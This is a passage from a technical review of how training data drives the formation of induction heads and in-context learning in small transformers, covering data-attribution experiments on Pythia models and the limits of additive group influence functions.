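Another limitation is that the proof requires the embedding vectors for different tokens to be at right angles, so that no token resembles another. In actual language models, similar words have similar vectors, so a model can partly match "mortality" with "death". The theory therefore does not cover the looser parallels that Chen and colleagues found important for few-shot learning. The proof also keeps the matrices that attention heads use to write their output fixed, and the researchers only sketch how to extend it to networks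 that learn these matrices.

The proof also covers only networks that already consist entirely of the elementary operations, which is not true of a network with random initial weights. Musat and colleagues observed that their networks' weights moved towards combinations of these operations during training, but did not prove that this must happen.

For a finite corpus, the average gradient is a sum over the documents it contains, so the cancellation between *a b ... a* and *u v ... u* is incomplete if the corpus has many sequences of one kind and few of the other. With fresh random data, such imbalances change from batch to batch and average out, but they persist when a network trains repeatedly on the same corpus. The network may also begin to memorise the rare tokens, which reduces the push towards the induction circuit below the value in Theorem 2.

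The reasoning behind Theorem 3 implies that documents with more reliable repetitions push the model more strongly towards the induction circuit. Suppose that 1% of documents contain 100 reliable repetitions each and the other 99% contain one. If every repetition pushes equally hard, the repetitive 1% supply about half of the total push. Deleting them would have a large effect, and an attribution method would be right to rank them highly. But any other documents with as many reliable repetitions would have the same effect, so this account predicts that the induction head would survive a fixed-statistic test. The calculation overstates the effect of very repetitive documents, because their repetitions compete for attention and the model soon predicts them correctly.

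### Which induction circuit forms

The training data alone does not determine every feature of the trained network. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so a transformer with three layers of one head each could build it from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such networks on data from the same source. All the tokens were rare, so memorisation was impossible. They varied only two initial values: the tendency of layer 2 to match items that layer 1 had recorded, and the tendency of layer 3 to match items that layer 2 had recorded. After training, they tested each of the three circuits on its own to see which worked best.

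The initial values determined which circuit formed, and in some ranges a small change switched the result. The circuit that started strongest did not always form. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to form when its own matching tendency started high, but the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a high initial value in layer 2, which it does not use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 did best when both values were high, although one of them belongs to a competing circuit.

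The researchers attribute this to cooperation and competition between the circuits. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 can coexist with the one in layers 1 and 3 because both need layer 1 to attend to the previous token. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses layer 2 for this instead, so it conflicts with both. If it starts out strong, it can suppress the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which gives the one in layers 1 and 2 a chance to develop. This explanation comes from a very restricted experiment, in which only seven directions in the weights could change.

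Larger networks can learn more than one solution to a task, while a network with only one attention head per layer has less room to do so. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, Singh et al. (2024) trained networks on synthetic data and found that the networks formed several different induction heads whose effects added up. By holding parts of the network's activity fixed throughout training, they also identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce an induction head.

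Initial weights can also determine whether in-context learning appears. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, networks trained on close to 10,000 items either memorised or learned in context, depending on the random seed, and few ended up in between. According to their equations, the time before in-context learning appears depends exponentially on the initial values of $w$ and $\beta$, so small differences in these values can determine whether memorisation or in-context learning develops first. Near the threshold, the number of items therefore determines only the probability of each outcome.

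If researchers retrain a model without certain documents and also change the random seed, an induction head may disappear from one layer because it has formed in another. They should either keep the initial weights fixed or search every layer for heads with a high prefix-matching score. They also need to test several seeds before attributing a missing head to the removed documents.

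## Tracing induction heads to individual examples and retraining without them

The previous experiments changed a property of the data and tested whether the model changed. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) instead started with trained induction heads and previous-token heads in small language models trained on ordinary text. They scored training sequences by their influence on each head, then retrained the models without the highest-scoring ones. Their work is the best evidence so far that identifiable pieces of text affect when an induction head forms.

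### From a head to a ranked list

Chen, Luo and Pan first measured prefix-matching scores throughout training and picked a head whose score rose sharply.

In the second step, Chen, Luo and Pan defined the quantity whose causes they wanted to trace. They used a probe of the head's function instead of the usual loss on test text. They generated sequences of random tokens ending with a token A that had occurred earlier, and calculated the average log-probability that the model gave to B, the token that followed A the first time.

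In the third step, they restricted the influence function from the first section to the weights of the chosen head, $\theta_h$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx -\,\nabla_{\theta_h} f_{\text{probe}}^{\top}\;\hat H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\;\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on training sequence $z$, $f_{\text{probe}}$ is the result of the probe, and $\hat H_{\theta_h}$ is an approximate Hessian for the head's weights alone. A sequence has a high positive score if training on it would change these weights so that the model copies more reliably. In the smallest model, a head has only about 16,000 of the 14 million weights.

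Even for one head, the full Hessian is large. The head's query and key matrices together have 8,192 weights in the smallest model, so their Hessian has about 67 million entries. Chen, Luo and Pan used an approximation called EK-FAC. If $x$ is the input to a weight matrix and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the simpler method K-FAC assumes that the two are independent and approximates the Hessian by

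$$H \approx A \otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so computing it only requires inverting a 128 by 128 matrix and a 64 by 64 matrix. EK-FAC keeps the directions this approximation finds but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the gradients of individual examples.

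The researchers treated the query and key matrices as one block because together they determine where the head attends. They scored the value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies, as separate blocks and added the three scores. Sequences selected with a probe that measured only whether the head attends to the right token strengthened the head less than those selected with the full probe.

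Because the formula covers only one head's weights, it leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but the formula doesn't count a sequence's effect on the induction head if the sequence helps only by strengthening the previous-token head. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that their score is a local approximation. They traced previous-token heads separately, with a probe that measures how much attention the head pays to the preceding token.

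### Deleting and duplicating the top tenth

Chen, Luo and Pan trained the four smallest models of the Pythia family with the original data order, settings and random seeds, and saved intermediate versions more often than Pythia's developers had. Scoring the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they scored every sequence from a window around the time the induction head formed.

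They then retrained the models in two ways. In the deletion runs, they ignored the model's errors on the highest-scoring sequences, which therefore had no effect on the weights. In the duplication runs, they inserted extra copies of those sequences at one point in training. Control runs deleted or inserted the same number of random sequences. For induction heads, the numbers were:

| Model (weights) | Window (training updates) | Sequences scored | Sequences deleted | Sequences duplicated |
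|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The deleted sequences make up 9.8% of the window in each model. The duplicated ones make up 12% in the largest model, slightly more than the 10% limit that Chen, Luo and Pan state. The windows cover less than 1% of Pythia's full training run, but most of the rest comes after the heads have formed. In the smallest model, the window also omits the first 1,000 updates, so any sequences in those updates that helped the head form later have no score.

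Deleting the top sequences delayed or weakened both kinds of head, while deleting random sequences had a negligible effect. Duplicating the top sequences made the heads form sooner than duplicating random ones. In the models with 70 and 160 million weights, the induction score fell after the duplication and then rose, which the researchers interpret as a sign of faster formation.

The prefix-matching score only measures where a head attends, so they also tested how the head affects the model's predictions. They gave the 14-million-parameter model sequences containing a random pattern *A B C* and, later, *A B*, and measured how much the model's score for *C* dropped when they disabled the head. This measure ranked the deletion, duplication and control runs in the same order as the prefix-matching score.

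Examples chosen by influence functions do not typically differ this clearly from randomly selected ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and Chenpeng Wang, observes that they often have little advantage over random examples when the only change is how heavily the examples count in training. That observation is about the behaviour of whole models, not single heads.

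The retrained models kept Pythia's original seed, so the results don't show how much the effect of deletion would vary between initialisations. Even with the seed fixed, heads in the largest model sometimes exchanged roles after an intervention. One head's induction score fell by 0.26 while the scores of others rose. In the smallest model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1, and most changed in the same direction. In a larger model, a drop in the chosen head's score may therefore overstate how much copying ability the whole model has lost.

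Every experiment also deleted or added a group of at least 10,000 sequences. Chen, Luo and Pan used the individual scores only to rank sequences, and did not compare the sum of a group's scores with the change they observed after retraining. The results therefore show that the ranking can find an effective group, but they don't confirm the score of any one sequence. The effects of single sequences need not add up, so their scores may not predict the effect of a group.

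### The sequences with the highest scores

In the 14-million-weight model, the top 10% of sequences with positive scores account for up to half of the total positive influence. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) described a similar pattern for the outputs of models with up to 52 billion weights. A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence, but the influence of any single sequence was small. Anthropic also suggested that influence functions might be connected to individual circuits.

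The top tenth still contains tens of thousands of sequences, and its share refers only to positive influence. Some sequences have negative scores, so giving them more weight would weaken the head. Chen, Luo and Pan report that the positive scores add up to more than the negative ones in absolute value, but not by how much. If the negative total were more than half the positive total and the scores could be added, deleting the top tenth should have prevented the head from forming. They did not delete the sequences with the most negative scores, which would have tested whether those sequences hinder its formation.

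The highest-scoring sequences are extremely repetitive. One is an XML file that defines a colour scheme, in which each colour name is followed by a long, nearly identical block of encoded characters. Another is a database of university courses that repeats the same string of several hundred characters. Others include program code and a question about topology that repeats its LaTeX notation. Some sequences contain only a few letters repeated many times, and a person cleaning the corpus would probably remove them.

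These sequences matter for induction heads in general, not just the one used to select them. In the smallest model, the top sequences for the three strongest induction heads overlapped considerably with each other but much less with those for three other heads. When Chen, Luo and Pan took the 100,000 top sequences for one induction head and scored them for every head, most heads of other kinds had scores about a tenth as large. Deleting or duplicating sequences selected for one induction head also changed the other induction heads. The method therefore does more than find text that is hard to predict, because such text would have influenced all heads.

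### The same heads form without them

Deleting the sequences affected how fast the heads formed more than the final result. In most cases, deletion and duplication led to similar final scores. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the eventual formation of the heads is "a collective property of the general training distribution" and that the top sequences mainly change the rate.

They also divided the training window into intervals of 100 updates and found that high-scoring sequences were spread evenly over them, with no influx of repetitive text before the sharp rise in the induction score. This fits Reddy's equations, in which a constant supply of similar text can produce an abrupt change. But the published algorithm scores all sequences with the same set of weights, so the even spread may only show that repetitive text is well mixed through Pythia's data. It doesn't show that a sequence would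 have the same influence whenever the model read it.

The researchers then replaced the high-scoring sequences in updates 1,400 to 1,500, when the head was forming in the smallest model, with high-scoring sequences from other parts of training. Replacements from updates 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 and 1,900 to 2,000 all worked, and all did better than random replacements by more than three standard errors. The identity of the high-scoring sequences therefore hardly matters. This comes close to a fixed-statistic test, but the researchers matched the replacements by influence score and not by a statistic they had specified beforehand, so the result doesn't show which properties of the sequences matter.

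In another run, Chen, Luo and Pan ignored the errors on a random 95% of the sequences in the window, and the head still developed noticeably. Each sequence had a 1 in 20 chance of being kept, so the head's growth can't have depended on a short list of indispensable sequences from that window. The model had trained on complete data for more than 1,000 updates by then, so the run shows that an induction head can keep growing on a small sample of the data, but not that it would have started to form on one.

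*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes these findings in ways that are hard to reconcile. Chen, Luo and Pan write in one passage that circuits are "disproportionately driven by a sparse subset of high-leverage training signals", but in their list of contributions that induction head formation is "not driven by sparse sample subsets". They call the top sequences necessary, although the heads usually reach similar scores without them. Their lay summary for the machine learning conference ICML describes tracing circuits back to "the precise text snippets used during training".

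The claims are compatible if the first is about when the head forms and the second is about whether it forms at all. Some sequences contribute much more than others to forming an induction head, so removing 100,000 of them delays it, but enough other text contributes that the head still forms. "Necessary" is then too strong, and "precise text snippets" suggests more dependence on particular texts than the replacement experiment showed.

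### Does repetition explain the ranking?

Deleting the sequences with the highest influence scores lowers the corpus's rate of repetition, but random deletion hardly changes it, so random deletion is not a sufficient control for the statistical explanation. A better control would delete equally repetitive sequences with lower influence scores. Chen, Luo and Pan did not report this control.

The researchers did test a related control for duplication. They inserted text that contained the same repeated pairs and triples of adjacent tokens as the top sequences and was matched for entropy (how varied the tokens are) and domain (the type of source). Inserting the top sequences still strengthened the induction head more, so the researchers conclude that their method does more than find repeated pairs and triples.

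This is evidence against a simple version of the statistical explanation, in which only the number of short repetitions matters. It is weaker evidence that individual documents matter, because the control may differ from the top sequences in other statistics. The reliability of repetition, which Aoyama and colleagues found to be important, is one candidate. Suppose that a stretch of $L$ tokens appears twice in a text and everything around it is new. All $L$ tokens in the second copy are recurrences. The induction rule predicts the right successor for each of them except the last, after which new text begins. The reliability is therefore

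$$\frac{L-1}{L}$$

or 0.5 for a repeated pair, 0.67 for a triple and 0.98 for a stretch of 50 tokens. The top sequences often repeat long stretches. If one cut such a stretch into pairs and triples and scattered them through other text, the same short combinations would recur but the induction rule would fail much more often.

Chen, Luo and Pan do not report how they arranged the pairs and triples in the control, or how often and how reliably these repeated. The control might therefore have had a weaker effect because its repetitions were shorter or less reliable. A stricter test would match the control to the top sequences on the length of the repeated stretches, the distance between them and their reliability. If the top sequences still had a stronger effect, the statistical explanation would have to include some other property. If they did not, the influence scores would be a compute-intensive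 way to find text with long, reliable repetitions.

### Text generated from the patterns

The researchers also tried to separate the structure of the top sequences from their content. They gave the 2,000 sequences with the highest scores in the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and instructed it to ignore the subject matter and extract structural templates. DeepSeek-V3 produced about 900 different templates and wrote a short program for each. These programs generated new text to insert into the training data of all four models.

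| Model (weights) | Generated sequences inserted | Induction score without them | Induction score with them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

These are scores at the end of the training interval, and since the heads usually converge later, the increases probably reflect faster formation.

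The generated text shares patterns with the original documents but has different content. If the effect depended on specific documents, programs that fill templates with new material should not have reproduced it. A larger model, with 160 million weights, also provides evidence for structure. Templates from its own top sequences raised its score by only 2.6%, compared with 9.8% for templates from the smallest model, so the model's own influential documents were not its best source of templates. This one comparison doesn't establish that templates from small models are generally better, and the paper does not explain the difference.

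The experiment has two limitations as a test of structure. The researchers added the generated text to the usual data, so they showed that it can speed up the formation of induction heads but not that it can fully replace the original sequences. They also didn't compare how often and how reliably the original and generated texts repeat. A program that follows a template may produce more regular repetition than any natural document. Chen, Luo and Pan suggest that every generated sequence is a perfect example of its pattern, while natural ones also contain noise.

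This could explain why generated text did better than the natural top sequences when the researchers inserted up to 50,000 sequences into the smallest model's training data. With 100,000, the natural sequences did better. The researchers think the generated text ran out of variety because it all came from a limited number of templates. If so, how much a sequence helps depends on how many similar ones the model has already trained on, since variety is a property of the whole set of sequences.

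Spreading the same natural sequences over updates 900 to 1,400 consistently worked better than inserting them all after update 900. For generated text, the better schedule depended on the number of sequences, and the researchers do not explain why.

It is unclear whether any of these results apply to large models. Chen, Luo and Pan calculated scores for two OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain either of them. The scoring took about 80 hours on one A100 graphics processor for the smaller model and 384 for the larger. The top sequences included alphabetical lists of words, monthly figures in tables, numbered television episodes and lists of similar search phrases. The researchers think larger models may respond to more abstract kinds of recurrence and less to exact repetition. Without retraining, the results show only which sequences the formula ranks highly. Experiments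 support the rankings only in models of up to 160 million weights.

### Sequences that support in-context learning

Chen, Luo and Pan also measured in-context learning in their retrained models, as the difference in loss between early and late tokens in Wikipedia text. Deleting the top sequences reduced in-context learning along with the induction score, and duplicating them increased both. The researchers consider this causal evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning, though they acknowledge that another factor could affect both. For instance, highly repetitive text may also train other parts of the model to use repetition. The loss difference also includes the benefit of copying, so the result doesn't show whether the same sequences help a model learn a task from examples.

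In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) searched for training text that improves the few-shot accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a fully trained language model with 6.7 billion weights. They used six classification tasks, such as identifying spam or judging whether a film review is positive. They scored 2.5 million sequences of 2,048 tokens each, about 3% of the model's training data.

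Their method is simpler than an influence function. For each task, they calculated the gradient of the loss on prompts that contain four solved examples of every possible answer. They then compared this gradient with the gradient on each training sequence. If the two point in similar directions, a training step on the sequence should also improve the model's answers to the prompts. They selected the 400 most similar sequences, trained the original model briefly on them, and used the updated model to calculate a new gradient for the task and select another 400. They did this for up to five rounds, selecting up to 2,000 sequences in total.

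Training the original model on the selected sequences took at most 125 updates. Accuracy at identifying spam was 45.1% originally, 64.7% after training on the selected sequences and 46.6% after training on the same number of random ones. For film reviews, it was 83.2% with selected sequences and 75.9% with random ones. The selected sequences led to higher accuracy than random ones on four of the six tasks used to select them. For most tasks, the selected sequences did not improve accuracy on prompts without solved examples, which suggests that they helped the model use the examples and not just answer the questions.

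Han and colleagues tried different numbers of rounds and reported the best result, which favours the selected sequences. They also used a lenient criterion for improvement, counting any gain larger than one standard deviation of five random runs. The large gains for spam and film reviews are well above that threshold, but some of the smaller ones may be due to chance.

After selecting the sequences, they looked for properties that distinguish them from random text and found three:

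- The selected text was no closer to the tasks in subject or style. For film reviews, it was even less similar than random text.
- Word frequencies were less skewed within each sequence, so rare tokens made up a larger share of the text.
- Distant context was less helpful for predicting the next token. Han and colleagues measured this as the loss with an average of 128 tokens of context minus the loss with 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens.

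The word-frequency result resembles Chan and colleagues' finding that rare classes matter, but it concerns the slope of the frequency distribution within a single sequence, not across the whole dataset. A corpus can have a long tail of rare words overall even if a few of those words recur often in some documents.

The third property is surprising because one might expect a model to learn to use context by training on text where context is very useful. Han and colleagues suggest that these sequences contain distracting passages, so the model has to learn which parts of a long context are relevant. A prompt with examples of several different answers poses a similar problem.

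These sequences are very different from the XML files and repeated letters that Chen, Luo and Pan found. In a document that repeats itself at long range, distant context makes prediction much easier. The contrast fits the earlier evidence that few-shot learning and induction heads depend on different properties of text, but the two studies also looked at different stages of training. Han and colleagues started with a fully trained model, which had probably already learned to copy and had little more to gain from simple repetition. They note that other sequences may have supported in-context learning earlier in training. Their results therefore show which text improves in-context learning once a model has the ability, but not which text first produced it.

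Han and colleagues call their analysis of these properties mainly correlational. They suggest testing it by training a model on text chosen or constructed to have many rare tokens, or distant context that is hard to use. They did not run that experiment, so it is unknown whether other text with the same properties would have improved the model as much as the selected sequences did.

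## When the scores of single examples do not add up

The retraining by Chen, Luo and Pan did not test whether the scores of single sequences add up to the effect of the whole group. Whether they do depends on the interaction, which is the part of the group effect not included in the sum of the individual effects. Linear regression has an exact formula for the group effect, and researchers have measured group effects in classifiers and small neural networks by retraining them.

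### Where additivity comes from

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, trace the additivity of influence scores to two linear approximations. Suppose that someone removes a set $S$ from $n$ training examples. As with a single example, give every member of $S$ a small additional weight $\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=-1/n$ removes the whole set. Training finds the weights $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ at which the gradient of the total loss is zero:

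$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ shows how fast the weights move:

$$\Big[H(\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\sum_{i\in S}H_i\Big]\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta_\varepsilon)$$

Here $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on example $i$, and $H(\varepsilon)$ is the average Hessian over all $n$ examples. At $\varepsilon=0$, the bracket is simply the Hessian $H$ of the fully trained model. The usual method calculates the speed at that point and assumes that it stays constant until $\varepsilon$ reaches $-1/n$. With $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta)$, the estimated movement of the weights is

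$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}u_i$$

The other approximation assumes that the measured quantity $f$ changes in proportion to this movement:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-S})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top u_i$$

Each term now depends on only one member of the group, so the group's score is the sum of its members' scores. The effect of retraining without the group may not equal this sum. Removing examples also removes their curvature from the training loss, which changes the bracket and therefore the speed at which the weights move. The slope of $f$ may also change as the weights move.

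### Redundant and complementary examples

Heo and colleagues correct the approximation of $f$ by including its curvature. With $H_f$ for the Hessian of $f$ and $d=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}u_i$ for the estimated movement of the weights, their estimate is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-S})-f(\hat\theta)\approx d^\top\nabla f(\hat\theta)+\tfrac12\,d^\top H_f\,d$$

Multiplying out the last term gives one number for each example and one for each pair:

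$$\tfrac12\,d^\top H_f\,d=\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\kappa_{ii}+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\kappa_{ij},\qquad \kappa_{ij}=u_i^\top H_f\,u_j$$

The terms $\kappa_{ii}$ would be there even if each example were removed alone, so they belong to the individual effects. Subtracting those effects from the group effect leaves the interaction:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\kappa_{ij}$$

If someone adds the group instead of removing it, the linear term changes sign but the interaction does not.

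Suppose a model has two weights, currently at $(1,0)$, and its loss is $f=(w_1^2+w_2^2)/2$, which is now 0.5. Two new training examples would each move the weights by $(-0.5,0)$. Adding one reduces the loss by 0.375, to 0.125. Adding both reduces it by 0.5, to zero, which is less than the 0.75 obtained by summing their separate reductions. The examples are therefore redundant, with an interaction of $+0.25$. The additive influence score would predict a reduction of 1, twice the initial loss.

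Now suppose the two examples move the weights by $(-0.5,1)$ and $(-0.5,-1)$. Either one alone raises the loss to 0.625, so someone who tested them separately would reject both. Together they reduce the loss to zero. They are complementary, with an interaction of $-0.75$.

The number of pairs in a group grows much faster than the number of examples. A group of ten has 45 pairs, while a group of 100,000 has about 5 billion. If the examples are similar enough that most pairs interact in the same direction, the total interaction can exceed the sum of the individual effects, even though each pair contributes very little.

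For classifiers, Heo and colleagues show how the interaction depends on the labels. In logistic regression with two classes,

$$\kappa_{ab}=(\sigma_a-y_a)(\sigma_b-y_b)\;x_a^\top M\,x_b$$

where $x$ is an example's input, $y$ is its label (0 or 1), $\sigma$ is the model's estimated probability that the label is 1, and $M=H^{-1}H_fH^{-1}$. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are. The errors $\sigma-y$ have the same sign if the labels agree and opposite signs if they differ. Two similar examples with the same label are therefore redundant, while two similar examples with different labels are complementary because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies. The researchers found the same pattern in neural networks trained on images. The class pairs with the lowest average $\kappa$ were different classes that look alike, and those with the highest were images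 from the same class.

Whether two examples are redundant also depends on the state of the model. Aoyama and colleagues found that the final prefix-matching score follows an S-shaped curve as the amount of reliable repetition increases. On the lower part of such a curve, two repetitive documents together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. On the upper part, they raise it by less. So the same pair can be complementary in a corpus with little repetition and redundant in one with a lot.

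### The curvature that disappears with the examples

The correction by Heo and colleagues still treats the movement of the weights as linear. In some cases, this is where the entire interaction arises. If $f$ is a prediction made by linear regression, it is a linear function of the weights, so $H_f$ is zero and every $\kappa_{ij}$ vanishes. Group effects still do not add up. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact change in the prediction for an input $x$ after removing $S$:

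$$x^\top N^{-1}X_S^\top\,(I-M_S)^{-1}\,r_S,\qquad M_S=X_S\,N^{-1}X_S^\top$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the inputs of the removed examples, $r_S$ lists the original model's errors on them, and $N=X^\top X$ summarises the inputs of the whole dataset. The inverse expands into the series $I+M_S+M_S^2+\dots$, and keeping only $I$ gives the additive influence score. The next term, $M_S$, adds the effects of pairs of examples, and later terms add the effects of longer chains.

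The diagonal entries of $M_S$ are leverage scores, which measure how strongly an example affects the model's prediction at its own input. The off-diagonal entries measure how strongly one removed example affects the prediction for another. If all the off-diagonal entries are zero, the leave-one-out effects add up exactly.

Identical copies are the clearest case in which they are not zero. If a dataset contains $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$, Hu and colleagues show that

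$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}$$

If ten copies of an example have a leverage of 0.001 each, removing all ten has about 10.1 times the effect of removing one, so adding up the individual effects works well. If each has a leverage of 0.09, removing all ten has 91 times the effect of removing one, about nine times the sum. Removing one copy changes little because the model is still trained on the other nine, but removing all ten leaves no copy to compensate. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first.

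Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, had earlier derived a correction of this kind for models in general. Apart from factors that depend only on the group's share of the dataset, it adds the following to the movement of the weights:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}H^{-1}H_i\,u_j$$

Each term combines the curvature of one removed example with the displacement that another causes. It plays the same role as $M_S$ in linear regression. The derivation assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small.

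### A mechanism with a threshold

Both corrections assume that the model's behaviour near its present weights predicts the effect of removing a large group. An invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 interchangeable sequences and a mechanism forms if at least 600 of them are present. Let $f$ be 1 if the mechanism forms and 0 otherwise.

Removing any one of the 1,000 sequences from the corpus has no effect, because the remaining 999 are more than enough to produce the mechanism. The leave-one-out effects therefore sum to zero, even though removing 500 sequences destroys the mechanism. A researcher who tested each sequence separately would conclude that none of them mattered.

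If the corpus contains exactly 600 of the sequences, removing any one destroys the mechanism, so every leave-one-out effect is $-1$. These effects sum to $-600$, but removing all 600 sequences changes $f$ by only $-1$. Judged by its own effect, each sequence looks solely responsible for the mechanism.

Including the effects of pairs does not help. With 1,000 sequences, removing any two also has no effect, and the smallest group whose removal changes $f$ has 401 members. With 600, removing two sequences has an effect of $-1$, although their individual effects sum to $-2$, so each pair has an interaction of $+1$. Adding the interactions of all 179,700 pairs to the original $-600$ gives a predicted rise in $f$ of 179,100, which is a far worse estimate than the uncorrected sum.

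Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid these contradictions. An example's Shapley value is the average change in $f$ when it joins the dataset, taken over every order in which the examples could be added one at a time. Here, the mechanism appears when the 600th sequence is added. Each of the 1,000 sequences is equally likely to be in that position, so each has a value of 1/1,000. The values add up to 1, which is the effect of adding the whole set.

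The scores of 1,000 sequences, each 0.001, do not predict the effect of removing only some of the sequences. The scores of 300 sequences add up to 0.3, but removing 300 from the full set has no effect on the mechanism. The scores of 500 add up to 0.5, but removing 500 makes the mechanism disappear entirely. The scores also do not show what property the sequences share, which someone would need to know to replace them with others.

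A prefix-matching score changes more smoothly than $f$ does here, but similar problems can arise whenever a corpus contains much more of something than a mechanism needs. The induction head that Chen, Luo and Pan studied kept developing when they ignored the errors on a random 95% of sequences. Ordinary text may therefore contain such a surplus, at least for a head that has already begun to form.

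### How well sums predict retraining

Additive scores may work better on real datasets than these examples suggest. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested them on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital readmissions and handwritten digits. They trained logistic regression models and, for each dataset, chose 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the task difficult, they formed most groups from examples that shared something, such as similar inputs, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test example. They then removed each group in turn and retrained the model.

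The sums ranked the groups almost correctly. Spearman correlations between predicted and actual effects, which compare only their order and equal 1 if the orders are identical, ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. But the predicted sizes were often far off, and usually too small. Hammoudeh and Lowd, summarising earlier work, likewise report that a group of related examples generally has at least as large an effect as the sum of its members' influences.

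Koh and colleagues found an exception to the underestimation when $f$ was the loss on a test example and removing the group reduced that loss. The interaction term of Heo and colleagues would produce this asymmetry. If $f$ curves upwards, the term is positive whether the group helps or harms, so it adds to the rise in loss from removing helpful examples but offsets part of the fall from removing harmful ones.

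A more accurate estimate, which recalculates the Hessian without the removed examples, came close to the results of retraining on most datasets. For these models, the additive scores were therefore wrong mainly because they ignored the lost curvature. The more accurate estimate requires inverting a new Hessian for every group, which would be impractical for large networks.

Koh and colleagues could not explain why the rankings were so good. They could prove a close relationship only in special cases, such as removing copies of a single example from a model with a strong penalty on large weights. They also constructed groups in artificial data whose summed scores had the opposite sign to the more accurate estimate. Part of the agreement on real data may reflect group size, since the largest groups had 100 times as many members as the smallest and would tend to have larger predicted and actual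 effects.

They also tested groups that arose naturally. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, labeled by rules that people had written, the sums put the rules in exactly the right order of their effect on the test loss. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation between the summed and actual effects of each worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the type of text. Sums of influence scores can thus identify which source of data matters most in such models, even if they are inaccurate about how much it matters.

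Basu and colleagues tested whether their correction improves on these sums. They used logistic regression on artificial data and on handwritten digits, and removed between 1.6% and 60% of the training examples. Most of their results concern a single misclassified test example. The correction helped little for small random groups but much more for large ones. When they removed half the digits, it improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by over 55%. When all the examples in a group came from the same class, the correlation improved by at least 15% at every group size.

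These results did not carry over to neural networks. In a network with two hidden layers, both the original and the corrected scores underestimated the effects of groups, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

Heo and colleagues obtained better results for neural networks by correcting the approximation of $f$ instead. They tested six combinations of dataset and model, and the models included logistic regression, small networks and ResNet-9, an image classifier with nine layers. For each combination, they chose 50 groups of training examples, retrained the model without each group and measured the change in its average test loss. Each group had 400 examples, or 100 for one small dataset, and consisted of a randomly chosen example and those for which the model made the most similar predictions.

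Additive scores ranked the groups well for handwritten digits, but for the hardest combinations their correlation with the results of retraining was close to zero. Adding the interaction term improved the correlation in all six combinations, by as much as 0.67. The groups for each combination were the same size, so a method could not succeed just by predicting that larger groups have larger effects. But the researchers deliberately chose groups of similar examples, for which they expected additive scores to perform poorly, so the improvement may be smaller for more varied groups.

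Heo and colleagues also tried adding the correction by Basu and colleagues, but it made the scores unstable. They think this is because a neural network's weights need not change smoothly as the training examples are reweighted, whereas the test loss changes smoothly with the weights. If they are right, the part of the interaction that arises from the lost curvature remains hard to estimate in neural networks.

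In all of these experiments, the quantity $f$ was a prediction or a loss, not a measure of a mechanism. Most of the models were also far simpler than a transformer.

### Choosing an influential group

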